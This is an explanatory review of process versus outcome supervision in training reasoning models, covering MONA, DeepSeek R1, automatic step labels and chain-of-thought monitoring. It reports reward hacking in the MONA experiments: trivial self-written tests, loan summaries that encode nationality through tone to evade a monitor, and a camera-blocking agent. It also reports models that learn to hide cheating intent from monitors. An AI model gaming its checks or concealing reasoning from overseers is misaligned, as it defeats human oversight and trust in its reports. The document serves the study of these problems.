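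Some source of information about good reasoning seems to have helped, whether human-written solutions or a reward model that judges steps. Surprisingly, the reward model did not need step labels. The ORM learned only from final answers, but its judgments of steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and labels based on final answers, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier for a model than working out the answer. It cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% in the generator that had started from five examples.

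They warn against expecting the same result in other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. This weakens the case for a negative tax in general. Insisting on good process sacrifices little where good process and good outcomes go together. The tax matters where they conflict, which is rare in school mathematics.

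### Would the claim hold for long tasks?

Ought wanted process supervision most for long projects, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expects its alignment tax to be highest there. He considers a strict form in which the AI thinks for a while in isolation and then proposes an action. People audit some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit changes only the behaviour that led to that one proposal.

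Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrow problem. Training would no longer embolden an AI by rewarding it when it gains money or influence through slightly improper means that nobody notices. But the AI might still acquire goals that its developers never intended, which Byrnes regards as a separate and very large problem. Byrnes also thinks that once AI is powerful enough to transform the economy, the tax could be infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way could achieve nothing significant.

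Training would reward the AI for proposals that look good to an auditor, rather than for advancing the project. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. That may be the right question, but to reward it, an auditor would have to prefer it to a thousand or a million similar proposals, and would need to know much of what the AI had learned during the project. Auditing could therefore take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

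Auditors would also struggle to judge an AI's requests for information. For example, an AI working on laser sensors might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor cannot see whether the AI is unsure, so training favours requests that seem informative to the auditor over requests that would fill gaps in the AI's knowledge. Strict process supervision would also rule out good actions whose reasons people cannot follow. Byrnes gives the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder.

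None of this contradicts OpenAI's result, and Byrnes allows that the tax may be zero or negative for present systems. A labeller in the mathematics experiment could see the whole problem and every earlier line on one page, so the argument about context is weak there. It becomes stronger with each week of work that an auditor has not followed. Byrnes also warns that the argument assumes future AI will learn more like a human brain than like today's language models, and worries that good counter-arguments exist.

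### Google DeepMind's experiments with MONA

The most developed reply comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and one of its developers confirmed to Byrnes that it is the same idea. Each action earns credit only for

r_i + A_i

where r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Any planning ahead that training rewards must therefore make sense to the overseer in advance.

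Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents reward hacking that takes several steps. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want. In the main experiments, both kinds of training used identical step rewards and differed only in whether earlier actions got credit for later rewards.

In a coding task, researchers prompted a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The model wrote test cases for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed the tests. A language model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and a program that passed them, so it earned a high reward but did poorly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward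 but did better on the separate tests.

A second task had the model summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, the model scored almost perfectly, with almost no penalties. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it scored about 70%, and changing the stated nationality made no difference to its performance.

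These results show that the safety premise in OpenAI's argument needs correcting. Step rewards alone did not prevent the hacks, because ordinary RL taught the model to take acceptable-looking steps that set up a higher reward later. The loan experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring itself teaches concealment, because the model still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it, probably because it was already disinclined to mention it before RL.

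How the overseer forms its approval also matters. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and the hack returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out several methods of automatically producing step labels from outcomes.

Whether MONA carries a tax depends on the measure. In the coding task, it earned less reward but scored higher on the better tests, so its tax was negative by the standard the designers cared about. In the loan task, the 30 points it lost came entirely from information the model was not supposed to use. But the researchers chose these environments because they encourage reward hacking, so the experiments do not show how large the tax would be on tasks where the reward is sound. Farquhar and colleagues expect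 MONA to earn less reward almost by definition, agree with Byrnes that it would struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

They also answer the worry about auditors by arguing that judging a plan is usually easier than making one, so an overseer need not be able to do the project alone. The AI can explain its proposal, and the overseer can commission research before approving it. The discussion in Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post on MONA (2025) adds that an overseer can see the history of the task and, in simple computer work, the immediate result of a click, so it could reward the AI for going back after a mistake.

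In theory, the tax can be zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's estimates match the true future value of each action under that strategy. If the estimates instead match the value of continuing as a given expert would, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Byrnes's infinite tax is therefore not inevitable, but the overseer must already know a great deal about the aeroplane to estimate the value of a question about bolts accurately.

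The language-model tasks had only two steps each. The researchers tested longer sequences in a small grid world, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. A planner that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, but one trained with MONA did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, though they could still find a horizon that gave strong performance without the hack.

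*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same world to test a trained model as the overseer. In the data that Google DeepMind had released, an agent trained with ordinary RL hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with perfect approval did the task as intended in 99.9%. With learned approval, Heath's best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This drop may overstate the tax, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failure mainly to too little training. Heath had also trained part of the overseer to recognise the hack, an advantage that MONA is meant to do without.

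## What did AI developers adopt, and what did they drop?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which reported the 2023 mathematics experiment, has ten authors, and OpenAI names four of them (Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever) among o1's "foundational contributors". The same list includes Francis Song, who had worked on DeepMind's earlier comparison of process and outcome feedback.

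### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

Some of the same people worked on process supervision and o1, but that does not show that o1 learned from step labels. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk by three of o1's developers, Ahmed El-Kishky credited a very large-scale RL algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, but he did not say what the algorithm rewarded.

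Lightman came closest to describing a link between process supervision and o1 in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and had helped build "various different bespoke systems" to do so. The method behind o1 then beat all of them on mathematics tests. The 2023 reward model was presumably one of these systems, though he did not name it.

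Lightman also recalled reading chains of thought in which the model noticed it was stuck and went back to try something else. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had discussed at length how to produce such behaviour, and then saw it emerge once the model could think for longer. This account is consistent with training on final answers alone, but it doesn't rule out rewards for individual steps. No public source shows that OpenAI used such rewards to train o1.

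### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about how it trained a similar model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with R1-Zero, which learned by RL on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek gave the model one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not judge the reasoning itself.

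For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If four of the 16 attempts are right and the format rewards are all equal, A_i is about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, so training discourages a good line in a failed attempt as much as the line that made it fail. Step labels were meant to solve this problem. DeepSeek managed without them, using about 5.3 million attempts over the whole run.

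R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, solved 97.3% of the MATH-500 problems with one attempt at each, whereas OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2% in 2023 by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. The underlying models were very different, so these results can't establish which kind of supervision works better. But R1 did show other developers that they could train a strong reasoning model without step labels.

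Guo and colleagues tried PRMs early on and give three reasons for dropping them. One is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI had avoided this by training its generator to write one step per line. R1-Zero's attempts, by contrast, could run to 65,536 tokens and included revisions and changes of approach. If the model writes a false line and withdraws it a page later, it is unclear whether a labeller should mark an error.

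Labelling was also a problem, because labels from models might not be good enough and people could not produce enough labels themselves. Finally, the researchers argue that RL against a learned judge inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

The paper gives no figures for its PRM trials, and the researchers caution that the failed trials do not prove the approach cannot work. They ran into reward hacking with another learned reward model, which scored responses to general requests by human preference. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer training against it could lead to hacking.

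They still considered PRMs good at ranking a model's answers and guiding a search. But they objected to using PRMs as a reward in large-scale RL, which OpenAI's 2023 experiment had not tried.

DeepSeek did have some direct influence on how R1 reasoned. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English, so the researchers rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. If readable reasoning counts as a safety benefit, the drop in performance is a small alignment tax of the ordinary, positive kind.

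### When outcome data should be enough

Jia and colleagues proved that learning from total rewards is statistically about as easy as learning from step rewards. Their theorem does not directly explain DeepSeek's success, because it applies to a fixed set of recorded attempts, while R1-Zero kept generating new ones. The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of rewards for individual steps. That assumption fits a task where each step contributes separately better than it fits a proof, which one false step can ruin.

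The assumption about coverage matters most for language models. With H steps and n recorded attempts, the bound on the error is proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

where C measures how well the data covers the behaviour of the policy under evaluation. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts do. Suppose the policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of 20 steps. It is then about a million times as likely to make all 20 choices in a row. If the same situations recur whatever came before, C is still only 2, because it compares single steps and not whole attempts. Proving that this is enough was the paper's main advance.

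Situations rarely recur like this in text. When each token is an action, the situation is everything written so far, so the final situation contains nearly the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts, or about a million in the example. The guarantees for step labels depend on the same ratio. The theorem still gives no reason to expect a large gap between the two kinds of data, but it no longer guarantees that either will work with a realistic amount.

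### How programs replaced the labellers

Developers who still wanted step labels looked for ways to get them without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. A model, the "completer", takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times, and a program checks the final answers. If six are right, the step's soft score is 6/8, or 0.75. Its hard score is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained their PRM on hard scores because these were simpler to use and worked about as well.

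The method produced labels for about 440,000 solutions, and Wang and colleagues used the resulting PRM both for RL and for choosing among solutions. Rewarding each step raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM instead, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards can therefore help in RL, at least on a small scale. But after this training, the PRM was worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved model's solutions to MATH problems. The researchers suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model, which is the retraining problem that DeepSeek later described.

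These scores measure the completer's chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A sound first step on a very hard problem may score zero because the completer cannot solve the rest. A false step may score well if the completer ignores or repairs it, or reaches the right answer by luck. A stronger completer would also give the same step a different score. Hard scores are especially lenient because they count a step as good if any continuation succeeds. If each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. In a check of 160 steps from GSM8K, hard scores based on four continuations agreed with human labels 86% of the time, and agreement fell when the researchers sampled more continuations.

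Using the chance of success as a reward in RL is also risky. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by that chance can lead to a worse policy, while rewarding the change in that chance preserves the best one. If a model writes a filler line and its chance of success stays at 0.75, the first method still adds 0.75 to its total reward, while the second adds nothing.

Alibaba's Qwen team showed the weakness of such labels in December 2024, when it introduced the benchmark ProcessBench. Most existing PRMs did badly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than both general language models prompted to criticise each step and a PRM that the team had simply trained on PRM800K. In their January 2025 paper on the lessons of developing PRMs, Zhang and colleagues, also at Qwen, attributed much of the problem to labels that estimate whether a step will lead to a correct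 answer. They got better results when they kept only examples on which sampled continuations agreed with a language model that judged the steps directly.

### Step judges in 2026

In recent work, models reason before they judge each step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, describe TIPS, a method that trains a model without step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. RL rewards only that prediction. They hope that checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so that training improves both.

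They express the conditions for this as an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the model's written thought Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what its internal representation R held before it began to think. D is whether the solution is right, P_e is how often the model's verdict is wrong, H is uncertainty, and H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The thought must therefore contain information about the steps if the verdict is hard to guess without thinking, the model usually gets it right, and knowing which steps are sound nearly determines whether the solution is right.

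With 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues compare it with judges that learned from other kinds of label:

| Judge | Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
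| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a model judge | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | Final outcomes | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | None | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The top two rows share a base model, so they give the fairest comparison of automatic and human labels. Continuation-based labels did nearly as well as human ones on grade-school problems but much worse on harder ones. TIPS used a newer base model that reasons at length, and this reasoning was essential. Training raised a related Qwen model's score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it did not.

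Better error-finding did little to help the model choose answers. Given eight solutions per problem, the TIPS model picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model without the training. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

TIPS also helped less outside mathematics. On tasks where AI agents search for information or use tools, it raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. In terms of the inequality, the step labels leave much of the outcome uncertain.

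Mathematical proofs have no final answer to check, so they need a different source of labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Claude model writes each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. Lean then checks the steps in order, and a second model call separates mathematical errors from mistakes in the Lean code. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs, with no human labelling.

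The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter judge on these labels and another on PRM800K, using the same procedure and number of updates. On 200 held-out proofs, the judge trained on Lean labels got every step right 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the one trained on PRM800K and 48.2% for the untrained model. It also scored higher on three of four outside benchmarks. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM800K judge scored 83.0, compared with 74.9 for the Lean judge and 74.3 for the untrained model. PRM800K was still useful for short solutions with final answers, the kind of work its human labellers had judged.

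The Lean labels contain many errors. Another Claude model audited 30 steps labelled wrong for each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also did not test the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on proofs. When the judge chose among 16 attempts at International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

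Even so, developers have had reason to return to learned judges of reasoning for proofs. DeepSeek itself did so in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained with a learned verifier to write proofs.

### OpenAI's change of mind about chains of thought

In 2023 OpenAI argued that process supervision had a safety benefit because it rewards a model for a chain of thought that people endorse. When it announced o1 the next year, it argued that developers could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, but only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. It hid the full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. In the podcast interview, Brown compared hiding it to keeping a model's weights private.

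OpenAI's researchers supported this position in 2025, when they found that penalising a model for thinking about misbehaving can teach it to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway.

Penalising an unwanted thought has a different effect from rewarding a correct step. A model that stops writing a false line of algebra still has to find a true one to solve the problem. But a model penalised for writing about cheating on a test can leave out the remark and still cheat, leaving a monitor without that evidence. OpenAI's later position is therefore compatible with its finding that step labels help to pick correct solutions.

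It does weaken the safety argument OpenAI had built on that finding. A judge of steps sees only what the model writes, so rewarding steps that people endorse may also teach a model to write steps that merely look right. The more directly training rewards approval, the less an approved chain of thought reveals about the model. Rewarding only outcomes also affects the chain of thought, since RL strengthens whatever reasoning came before a success, but it puts less pressure on the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

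DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based its harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

### How long a task models can now manage

In the OpenAI talk of October 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's developers, estimated that the company's models could think for a couple of hours at most. When asked what kept the models from thinking for years, the speakers named training as one obstacle, since nobody wants to wait a year to train a model that thinks for a year. Outcome supervision has this problem because it gives no reward until an attempt ends.

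Models can nevertheless now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 its estimate was about an hour, based mostly on software tasks that a program could score. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. These tasks have checkable answers, so developers can use outcome rewards for this kind of work. Developers have published little about how much step-level feedback contributed to this progress.
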